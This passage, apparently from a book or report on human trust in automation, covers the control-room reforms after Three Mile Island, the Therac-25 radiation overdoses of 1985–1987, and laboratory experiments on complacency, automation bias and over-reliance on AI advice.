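The most direct correction was a requirement, recorded in the NRC's *Task II.D*, for plants to show the position of their relief and safety valves in the control room. The NRC's *References and Guidance* lists a regulation entitled "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position". The word "direct" rules out a light that shows only the command sent to the valve. The NRC also required plants with this type of reactor to install systems that detect the water level, so that operators would no longer have to infer it from the pressuriser.

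The rest of the control room was harder to change. According to the NRC's *Task I.D*, every commercial nuclear plant in the country, running or under construction, had to undergo a detailed review of its control-room design. Plants also had to install a safety parameter display, which gathers the most important readings in one place. The NRC considered the display too urgent to wait for other improvements. But when its staff checked the displays at 57 reactors, a large percentage did not meet the requirements, and in 1989 the agency sent plants examples of acceptable and unacceptable designs.

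The NRC commissioned a study of alarms and then closed the matter without new requirements. The design reviews could still lead a plant to improve its alarms, but this seems a modest response to an accident in which more than 100 alarms had sounded within minutes. Members of the President's Commission had disagreed about whether control rooms needed complete modernisation, but they all thought a few fairly inexpensive improvements would have made the accident much easier to manage.

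Training changed more. Simulators existed before the accident, but technical studies found that they were acceptable only in near-normal conditions and handled mixtures of water and steam badly, a serious gap because such a mixture had caused the misleading level in the pressuriser. The NRC issued guidance on simulators in April 1981, and Congress later directed it to set requirements for testing operators on them. The resulting rule, described in the NRC's *Task I.A.4*, made a simulator part of the operating test for a licence. A related regulation, available on FindLaw, requires a simulator modelled on a particular plant to reproduce that plant's expected response in both normal operation and accidents.

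It is hard to say how much this helped. In its cost-benefit analysis, the NRC assumed that better simulators would reduce operator error by 30%. The figure came mainly from engineers' judgement, because no studies had related error rates to the realism of simulator training. The assumption is plausible for accidents like Three Mile Island, which instructors can now rehearse, but weaker for faults that nobody has thought to program, a limit Bainbridge pointed out in 1983.

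### Computers that advise the operator

After the accident, the NRC also explored whether a computer could help operators decide what to do. One proposal was to simulate the reactor faster than real time, so that operators could see where an accident was heading. After two years of research, the agency concluded that no such device could be both fast and accurate enough to guide their actions. It redirected the work towards a tool for its own safety analysts, who could test different operator actions on a simulated accident without having to keep up with a real one.

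A second proposal, called disturbance analysis, was for software that would detect developing trouble and suggest a response. The NRC assumed that it would reduce operator error by only 2%. It also assumed that operators could act on 80% of the slower disturbances and prevent a shutdown in a quarter of those cases. On these figures, the industry would spend about $360 million and save about $870 million by keeping reactors running. The NRC warned that the costs and benefits were extremely hard to estimate. Even so, the calculation suggests that such software can pay for itself by preventing shutdowns while doing little to reduce human error, so commercial success would be poor evidence that it makes a plant safer.

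Machine-learning systems that predict equipment failures are now reaching control rooms, and their developers hope that AI will also filter alarms and recommend actions. This could help during floods of alarms like those at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven, where the operators had too much information and too little time to piece it together. A program could continuously compare the coolant's pressure with its temperature and report when the water is boiling.

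A program that treated the command signal to the relief valve as the valve's actual position could repeat the operators' mistake and present the result as a diagnosis. If it also hid the alarms that didn't fit that diagnosis, operators would have less chance of catching the error than they had in 1979. The program should therefore display the readings behind its conclusion, mark which are measurements and which are only commands, and keep the filtered alarms easy to access.

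## The Therac-25 radiation machine, 1985–1987: operators used to dismissing error messages

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died as a result. Its maker, the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed 11 of them in Canada and the United States. The standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

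Therac-25 operators, like those at Three Mile Island, saw warnings even on ordinary days. They had learned to clear many of them with a single key.

### How software replaced the interlocks

The machine treated tumours near the skin with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a target and passed the resulting X-rays through a cone-shaped filter that evened out the beam. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. The danger was that the turntable and the beam could be set for different treatments, which happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas.

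| | Electron treatment | X-ray treatment | The fault at Tyler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam current | Low | About 100 times higher | Set for X-rays |
| Equipment in the beam | Magnets that spread the electrons | Target and filter | Set for electrons |
| What reaches the patient | A broad, weak electron beam | A broad X-ray beam | A concentrated and extremely strong electron beam |

Makers of radiation therapy machines traditionally used hardware interlocks, physical devices that block a dangerous state whatever the computer does. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the electron beam. Leveson and Turner found that AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and used software for much of their work. One programmer had written that software over several years, partly by reusing code from older machines, and left very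 little documentation.

### Two doses at Tyler

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after an operation to remove a tumour from his back. He was prescribed 180 rads of electrons. (The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment is about 200.) The operator left him face down on the table, closed the door of the shielded room and typed the prescription at a terminal outside. She then noticed she had typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, a common slip because most patients received X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and tapped the return key to keep the other values. The screen indicated that the settings were verified and the beam was ready.

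Her correction had changed the turntable but not the beam:

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the program treated the prescription as complete and began setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
2. The program checked for corrections only at the start of this process. The operator finished hers within the eight seconds but after that check, so the beam kept its X-ray settings.
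3. A separate part of the program, which controlled the turntable, used the corrected entry and chose the electron position.
4. No part of the program compared the two, and the screen showed the prescription she wanted.

The operator pressed B to turn on the beam. After a moment the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine explained this as a "dose input 2" error, and the dose display showed 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P, for "proceed". The machine stopped again with the same message and reading.

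The patient had felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. He knew from his earlier treatments that this was wrong, and he was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. He pounded on the door until the operator let him out. The room had a camera and an intercom, but that day the video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed amount, on a spot about a centimetre across. The display had shown a low dose because the beam was too intense for the sensors that measured it. A doctor who examined the patient suspected an electric shock, and the clinic kept treating other patients with the machine for the rest of the day. The injured patient died of complications five months later.

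### Why pressing the key was normal

Pressing P looked like the right choice because the patient seemed to have received only 6 of 202 units and to need the rest. The software also classed Malfunction 54 as a minor fault. A serious fault caused a treatment suspend, after which the operator had to reset the whole machine. Malfunction 54 caused only a treatment pause, and the original software let operators clear up to five pauses in a row by pressing P. The pause was in effect a request for permission to continue, like the approval prompts of today's AI agents, but it gave the operator almost no information about what she was approving.

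The machine paused treatment very often. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, cites a therapist at another clinic who reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, or one every 12 minutes over an eight-hour day, all attributed to underdoses. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patients' safety. Technicians or the hospital physicist would get the machine working again, and treatment would resume.

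The documentation did not help operators tell dangerous messages from harmless ones. The operator's manual did not mention the malfunction codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. An AECL technician later testified that "dose input 2" meant a dose that was either too high or too low. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development work. The operator who had become insensitive to the messages also testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

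The possible harm was enormous, but from what the operators had seen and heard, it had almost no chance of happening, so checking hardly seemed worth the effort. Using the dose display to decide whether the patient had been treated fits the definition of automation bias. But the operator at Tyler had little else to go on, short of opening the door after every pause. Leveson and Turner argue that operators can't be made responsible for catching errors they have no way to detect.

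The same operator's next accident supports this argument. On 11 April 1986 she treated a man with skin cancer on his face, made the same correction and got Malfunction 54 again. This time the intercom worked. She heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, and ran into the room instead of pressing P. He had already received a fatal dose, so the intercom could not save him, and he died three weeks later. But a working intercom might have spared the first patient the second dose, and the clinic could have insisted on one without understanding the software.

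Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue" in the accidents, but this is only partly convincing. They are right that the first dose at Tyler came before any message, so better wording could not have prevented it. But the interface contributed to the fault. Operators had complained that entering prescriptions took too long, so AECL let them copy values by tapping the return key, which made it easy to finish a correction within eight seconds. A clear message could also have protected the second patient. If the screen in March had warned of a possible overdose, instead of showing "Malfunction 54" and a low dose reading, the clinic would have had a strong reason to stop using the machine.

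### The hospitals trusted the manufacturer

The Tyler clinic took the machine out of service the day after the first overdose, and two AECL engineers tested it for a day without reproducing the fault. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled asking about other overdoses and being told that AECL knew of none. But a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, had suffered a radiation injury the previous July, and AECL had investigated it. AECL's engineers suggested that an electrical fault was responsible, but an independent firm ruled this out. Hager found the machine's calibration satisfactory, and the clinic put it back into service four days before the second overdose.

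Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, had a similar experience that winter, when a patient developed a striped burn on her hip. They suspected her heating pad and X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the stripes. When they asked AECL, it sent two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the injury and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed it was an overdose because AECL had told them recent modifications made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

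The hospitals are hard to blame for this. They asked the manufacturer sensible questions, got false answers, and could not examine the software themselves. US law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, so each hospital knew little beyond its own case.

After the second overdose, Hager worked with the operator, who remembered exactly which keys she had pressed. They found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. Hager had to practise before he could produce it at will, and AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type. A novice would have been less likely to trigger the fault than this experienced operator.

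### The manufacturer trusted its own software

AECL's confidence is harder to excuse, because it had the code and reports from several clinics. Part of that confidence came from a safety analysis in March 1983, which used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analysis considered only failures of the computer's hardware and left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. Both figures also excluded the kind of failure that occurred at Tyler, where the computer's hardware was working but the program was wrong.

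AECL's claim of a 100,000-fold improvement was also unsound. After the Hamilton overdose, the company suspected a faulty switch that sensed the turntable's position, but it could not reproduce the failure and told the US regulator that it could not be sure of the cause. It still redesigned the switch system, and it calculated the improvement by assuming that the switch had caused the overdose.

AECL also had years of experience with the older code, which seemed to show that it was safe. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, investigated why his department's Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. He traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions, and found the same programming error that had caused the deaths at Tyler. On the Therac-20, separate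 circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error had only been a nuisance.

The older machine's good record was therefore partly due to its hardware interlocks, which had made the software error harmless but had also hidden it. AECL reused the code in the Therac-25, which didn't have those interlocks. The Therac-25's own early record was also misleading. Its software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL, as Leveson puts it, assumed that it was safe because it was reliable. AECL's quality assurance manager once told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

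### What the regulators required

Canada's radiation regulator had identified the problem with the P key before Tyler. During the Hamilton overdose, the operator had pressed P repeatedly while the display showed no dose. In November 1985, the regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend treatment. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press the key from five to three, which still allowed the second dose at Tyler.

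After the Tyler accidents, AECL wrote to clinics telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and disable the switch beneath it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and in May 1986 it declared the machine defective. AECL was still negotiating its corrections when another patient at Yakima received an overdose on 17 January 1987. A different programming error caused this overdose. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through part of the program, and the program then skipped its check of the turntable. The display showed no dose, the machine paused, and the operator pressed P. The patient, who should have received 86 rads in all, may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

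A second, unrelated error made it hard to argue that fixing the first would be enough. The FDA concluded that software alone could not assure safety, and in February 1987 it had AECL advise clinics to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The advice remained in effect until August. AECL's final plan, dated July 1987, changed both the error messages and the hardware.

| During the accidents | Under the final plan |
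|---|---|
| After many dose faults, the operator could resume with the P key | Every dose fault suspends treatment, and the operator must re-enter all the settings |
| Many messages consisted of a code number | Messages explain the fault, and the screen highlights those about dose rate |
| Shutting off an excessive beam depended on software | A separate circuit also stops the beam after a single excessive pulse |
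| Operators relied on the software for the turntable's position | An added sensor shows operators the position |

*Safety Analysis of the Therac-25*, another of Leveson and Turner's sidebars, reports that an outside consultant later inspected the most critical parts of the code and found no errors in the functions that spread the beam and selected its energy. But the code was too complex for this to give much confidence that there were none. AECL therefore protected both functions with interlocks that did not depend on the computer. This was sensible, since the earlier errors had remained in the code through years of use.

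### Standards for medical machines and software

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a safety standard for this type of machine that requires independent safeguards. Under the IEC (2009) edition, a machine whose performance drifts past set limits is presumed faulty, and an interlock must prevent it from continuing, so the operator cannot dismiss the fault. The current edition, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), adds computer interfaces and control, and also covers alarm systems. But requiring alarms does not ensure that operators will heed a message they have already seen 40 times that day.

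A separate standard, IEC 62304, governs how companies develop and maintain medical software, including programs that are themselves medical devices, such as diagnostic software. CENELEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the European version of an amendment to that standard, introduced risk-based software classification and requirements for older code. Both would have been relevant to AECL. IEC 62304 does not cover validation of the complete device, which falls under other standards, so following it would not by itself ensure that a machine had an interlock or readable error messages. A second edition is due in 2027, according to Critical Software, an engineering company.

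In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) argued that safety had not improved enough since the accidents. Engineers in medicine, aviation and nuclear power still often replaced hardware safety devices with software, and the FDA's strong initial response had given way to weak regulation. Operators were blamed for some later radiotherapy accidents even though they had been unable to see error messages or react to them. Leveson also warned that standards can limit safety efforts, because a company that meets them may feel it has done enough.

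## Laboratory experiments on trust in automation, 1989 to 2026

We can't tell from an accident what the same operators would have done with a different machine, such as whether the operator in Tyler would still have pressed P if the Therac-25 had seldom paused. Psychologists can test similar questions in a laboratory, where they decide when the automation fails and compare people who work with different versions of it. The participants are usually students with little at stake, so the results may not apply to cockpits and control rooms.

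### Trust and self-confidence in a pasteurisation plant

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the psychologist Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, first with Bonnie Muir and then with John Lee. The plant had to heat a liquid enough to kill bacteria without spoiling it. Participants could leave the equipment to automatic controllers or run it by hand. The researchers introduced faults, recorded which controls people left on automatic, and repeatedly asked them to rate their trust in the equipment.

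Muir and Moray found that operators used the automation they trusted and took over from automation they distrusted. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to separate equipment. Operators also monitored equipment less when they trusted it more. Monitoring less is efficient when the trust is deserved, but people who trust a machine too much are also the least likely to see evidence that it is unreliable.

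It is less clear how trust develops. Muir and Moray expected it to start with predictability (the machine behaves consistently), then dependability, and finally faith that the machine will cope with situations the operator has not yet seen. According to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, their results suggested the opposite order. But in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust, so neither order is well established.

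*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reported four experiments on a similar plant, and Lee and Moray published papers on this work in 1992 and 1994. They found that even a brief fault affected trust over several trials, so their model made each trust rating depend partly on the one before. As a simplified example, suppose an operator rates their trust in a pump at 8 out of 10, a fault lowers the rating to 4, and each trouble-free trial then closes half of the remaining gap. The rating rises to 6, 7 and 7.5 over the next three trials, which is still below the original 8.

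Operators also rated their confidence in their own manual control of the plant, and they tended to use the automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded that confidence. For example, an operator who rates their trust in the pump's automatic controller at 6 will probably leave it on if they rate their own skill at 4, but will probably take over if they rate their skill at 8. This may be one reason why, as Wickens notes, people's trust in automation is often only weakly related to how much they depend on it.

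Lee's model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how people used the three automatic controllers. That is unusually high for a model of human behaviour, but trust and self-confidence do not explain all of it, because the model also included each person's standing preference for manual or automatic control. A further experiment found that these preferences matched people's general attitudes to automation.

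The comparison with self-confidence extends Bainbridge's account of deskilling. Operators who know they have lost their manual skill may come to depend more on the automation even if they trust it no more than before.

A single trust rating can also hide differences in behaviour. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. When the two kinds of error were equally noticeable, they reduced trust by similar amounts. But people obeyed the alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses, and were more willing to carry on while it was silent when it was prone to false alarms. This is sensible, because if an aid misses half of all collisions but never gives a false alarm, operators should give its alarms their full attention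 and put very little confidence in its silence.

### Catching the failures of a steady machine

The early evidence for complacency came from accidents and pilots' reports, and the first attempt to produce complacency in a laboratory mostly failed. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone had people do a simulated air traffic control task for two hours, with or without an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed twice, once early and once late. People who had the aid were slower to respond to the first failure but not the second, and overall they detected conflicts about as well as those without it. The test was weak because the aid failed only twice and participants had little to do but watch for conflicts.

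In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 participants flew a simple computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic monitor checked for engine malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the monitor's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

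People whose monitor had constant reliability caught only 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people whose monitor's reliability kept changing. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. Surprisingly, people became complacent even with a constant monitor that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, which suggests that consistent performance can encourage complacency even when it is poor. In a second experiment, people no longer had to steer or manage fuel, and they caught nearly all the failures regardless of the monitor's reliability. Evidently, people could see the malfunctions but missed them when they had to attend to other tasks.

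These participants met many failures in two hours, while a real operator may go years without one. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman therefore had the monitor fail only once in a 30-minute session. People who also had other tasks were more likely to miss the failure, and more of them missed it when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. This is closer to the situation of the Flight 401 crew, who had to notice one change in an autopilot that had worked well until then.

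### Is complacency an explanation?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that complacency is a folk model, an everyday idea that sounds like an explanation but cannot be tested. If investigators call a crew complacent only because it failed to notice a descent, they have renamed the event without explaining it. No observation could prove them wrong, because they would not have called the crew complacent if it had noticed the descent.

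Moray accepted that people could be complacent but wanted a standard to judge them by. An operator with several tasks cannot watch everything at once, so even one who divides their attention perfectly will miss some faults. If a faulty reading stays on a display for ten seconds and the operator glances at it once every 30 seconds, the operator will catch about a third of the faults, roughly the detection rate in the constant groups of 1993. Looking more often would catch more faults but might also let the aircraft drift off course. Moray argued that researchers should first work out the best checking rate, given how often the automation fails and how serious each error is, and call operators complacent only if they check less often than that.

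Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that many experiments supported complacency and related ideas, such as trust and mental workload, and that these ideas could predict performance. The best answer to the charge of circularity is to measure directly how much people check the automation. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in an experiment published the same year, in which 24 people used an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. Participants could verify each diagnosis only by opening certain readings, and the software recorded which ones they opened. They generally opened too few. When the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, the participants who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

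Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is therefore strong against accident reports that use the word without independent evidence, but weaker against experiments like this one. The 1993 experiment falls in between. It measured how many failures people caught, not how often they looked, so it cannot show that people with a constant monitor checked less than they should have. But all the groups had the same tasks and display, and people with a variable monitor caught more than twice as many failures. So those with a constant monitor could probably have caught more, although their other work might have suffered.

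### When an imperfect aid is worth having

In a NASA-funded experiment, Skitka had 80 students fly eight short simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, report when they passed points on a map, and press buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response, and the other half had no aid. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and was wrong about another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

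Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They still gave more correct responses overall than students without the aid.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
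|---|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 | −6.19 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

(The middle row is the third row minus the first.)

The aid prevented about 11.2 errors on ordinary events and caused about 6.2 on the events where it failed, so it was worth having if all errors are equally bad. If errors on failure events are worse, the aid is worth having only while each is less than about 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary error (11.18 ÷ 6.19). An airline could accept such an aid for routine radio calls, but the aid would do more harm than good if its failures tended to coincide with emergencies.

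The break-even point also depends on how often the aid fails. Skitka's aid failed on 12% of events, far more often than most equipment in an airliner. With the aid, students gave about 0.13 more correct responses per event when it was right and about 0.52 fewer when it failed. If these rates stayed the same but the aid failed on only 1% of events, an error on a failure event could be about 24 times as harmful as an error on any other event before the aid did more harm than good. The rates would probably change, because people tend to check a more reliable aid less. But even if they missed every failure, the break-even point would be about 13 times. A very reliable aid can therefore be worth having even though its users are poor at catching its mistakes.

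The students added little to the aid's performance in this experiment. Those who used it averaged 88.67, while someone who obeyed it on every event and did nothing when it was silent would have scored 88. Their gauges were perfectly accurate, so they could in principle have scored 100. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when they combined the results of many experiments. On average, people working with AI did not outperform whichever of the two did better alone. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) notes that the choice of comparison therefore matters, since people can do better with an aid than without one even when another arrangement would do better still.

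The aid did not make the work feel easier, and students who had it were no better at tracking the target, so there is no sign that it freed their attention for other things. They also underestimated its reliability, estimating on average that it gave notice of 81% of events when the actual figure was 94%. It is therefore hard to explain their over-reliance as simply excessive trust. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the tasks made more errors of both kinds.

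### Failing to look, or not believing what they saw

A student who follows a wrong instruction from an automated aid may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the aid instead. To distinguish between these explanations, Skitka used written scenarios that gave people the information from both sources. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, the gauges indicated that the second was failing, and the students had to shut one down. They made this choice 18 times, with different figures for how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

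The students showed no overall preference for the computer. They usually followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they were about equally likely to choose either. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they do not look at the other information, not because they discount it. This is useful to designers, because making a gauge more prominent is easier than changing what people believe. But the scenarios removed much of what makes real decisions hard, since the students had no other tasks and knew exactly how reliable each source was.

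In two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear reactor, students showed a different bias. When one source recommended action and the other indicated that nothing was wrong, they often preferred to act, whichever source recommended it. In the car scenario, they were willing to pull over on the advice of the less reliable source only if the neighbourhood was safe. In the reactor scenario, they most strongly preferred a shutdown when a failure to act could release radioactivity. Some commission errors may therefore reflect a reluctance to ignore a warning. This reluctance may have influenced the Texas International crew who abandoned their take-off at Denver in 1976.

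In a study published in 1998, Mosier and three colleagues tested professional pilots in a flight simulator. At one point, the cockpit's message display falsely announced an engine fire while the engine's other indications remained normal. Pilots generally shut the engine down, and many later recalled other signs of fire that had not been there. This is a problem for accident investigators, who often rely on interviews with the crew, because a pilot who honestly reports having cross-checked a warning may be recalling what a real fire would have looked like.

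The pilots are also important because students and paid online participants may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the evidence of bias was much weaker where experts worked on realistic tasks. Several of the nine used people from Amazon's online labour market, who had no stake in the task and had reason to finish quickly. Some of the laboratory effect may therefore be ordinary lack of effort, but that cannot explain all of it, given the results for Mosier's pilots and the errors clinicians have made with computer aids in other experiments.

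### Which remedies work

Many organisations respond to over-reliance by adding a second person. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while both monitored the gauges and the aid. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone, possibly because each partner left the checking to the other. The co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which imitated a real co-pilot's other duties, so the experiment did not test a second person whose only job was to watch. No pilot did that job on Flight 401, although Eastern's training had called for one to do it.

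The same experiment compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, the second that they must, and the third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for the first group. The second group followed 3.31, which was not reliably fewer than the first. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no detectable effect.

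None of the training reduced omission errors. Accounts of this research disagree about which kind of error fell, but the detailed results clearly show that it was commission errors, as does the version that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published. A plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check at a particular moment, whereas a silent aid prompts no check, so the person has to keep looking at the gauges throughout the flight.

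Experience of failure seems to help more with routine checking. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's experiment, people whose training included a few wrong diagnoses by the automation later opened more of the relevant readings, although this did not eliminate commission errors. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman and two colleagues had participants do the monitoring task manually for ten minutes midway through. Participants caught significantly more of the automation's failures after it resumed the task. This supports Bainbridge's proposal that operators take manual control for part of each shift. She meant this to preserve skill, but it may also restore vigilance.

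The results on accountability are mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that the feeling caused the checking. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) reports an experiment in which students did make fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. The results may differ because professional pilots already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them.

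*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to reduce over-reliance on AI advice: asking people to decide before they saw the advice, delaying it, and making them press a button to see it. As a group, these designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than when the AI gave its recommendation with an explanation. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so makers of consumer products may not want to use them, although a hospital or an airline can require its staff to.

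Another option is for the AI to give no recommendation. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme connected some of the words. Some participants worked alone, some received a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, with or without further help, and some received only tools for exploring the evidence. The groups were about equally accurate, but people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence, while those who had only the tools behaved much like people working alone. People with only the tools took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw just a recommendation.

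Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell true cases from false ones from how readily they say yes. If *H* is the share of true cases they accept, *F* the share of false cases they accept, and *Z* converts each share into a position on a normal distribution, then

*sensitivity* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*threshold* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

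Two people can be equally accurate but have very different thresholds for accepting a case as true. Suppose half the cases are true. A cautious person accepts 69% of the true cases and 7% of the false ones, while a lenient person accepts 93% and 31%. Both are right 81% of the time, but if the cases were criminal suspects, the lenient person would accuse more than four times as many innocent people.

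The recommendations did not necessarily make people's judgement worse. People working alone had a high threshold, about 1.16 on a scale where zero is neutral. Recommendations lowered it by 0.19 to 0.34, so people were still cautious, but less so. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful false acceptances are compared with false rejections, and in a word puzzle neither does any harm. Benk and Miller also report that expertise did not protect people from the shift, but they tested members of the public and measured their knowledge of this kind of task. Forensic analysts, their example of professionals, might behave differently.

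### Over-trust and under-trust in recent experiments

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified both aircraft as incoming missiles, and its operators did not discover the mistake in time.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied a similar decision with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had up to ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

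In the easier trials, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Counting only the trials in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues put the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested as when told that it was still under test. The public hardly distinguished between the two, so on this evidence the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

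Military education may be the reason, but the experiment cannot establish this because the groups differed in other ways. The public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely familiar, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right. The public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores.

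Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, much more often than they followed wrong advice. They call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement. This form of disuse can be as dangerous as over-trust. They cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

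However, the 45% is probably much too high. The paper describes counting only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals are close to what one would expect if it had counted all the easier trials with AI advice. The public sample had 702 people with five easier trials each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so one would expect about 1,560 such trials. The paper reports 1,592. Participants whose first answer was already correct had no reason to change it, but they seem to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. Most cadets could identify the aircraft unaided, so this would inflate their figure considerably.

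Other studies provide better evidence of algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms human judgement. Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people can give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. These findings are compatible, because the first concerns people who have seen the algorithm fail. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) also cites a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues, who found more aversion in subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. The same person might therefore over-trust a system for years, then trust it too little after its first visible error, much as operators of the pasteurisation plant lost trust in a pump after a single fault and regained it only gradually.

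A large experiment with a routine office task did not find this pattern. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures to control the errors. For half the participants the first three figures were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. People may not have recognised the early errors, in which case they had no reason to lose trust.

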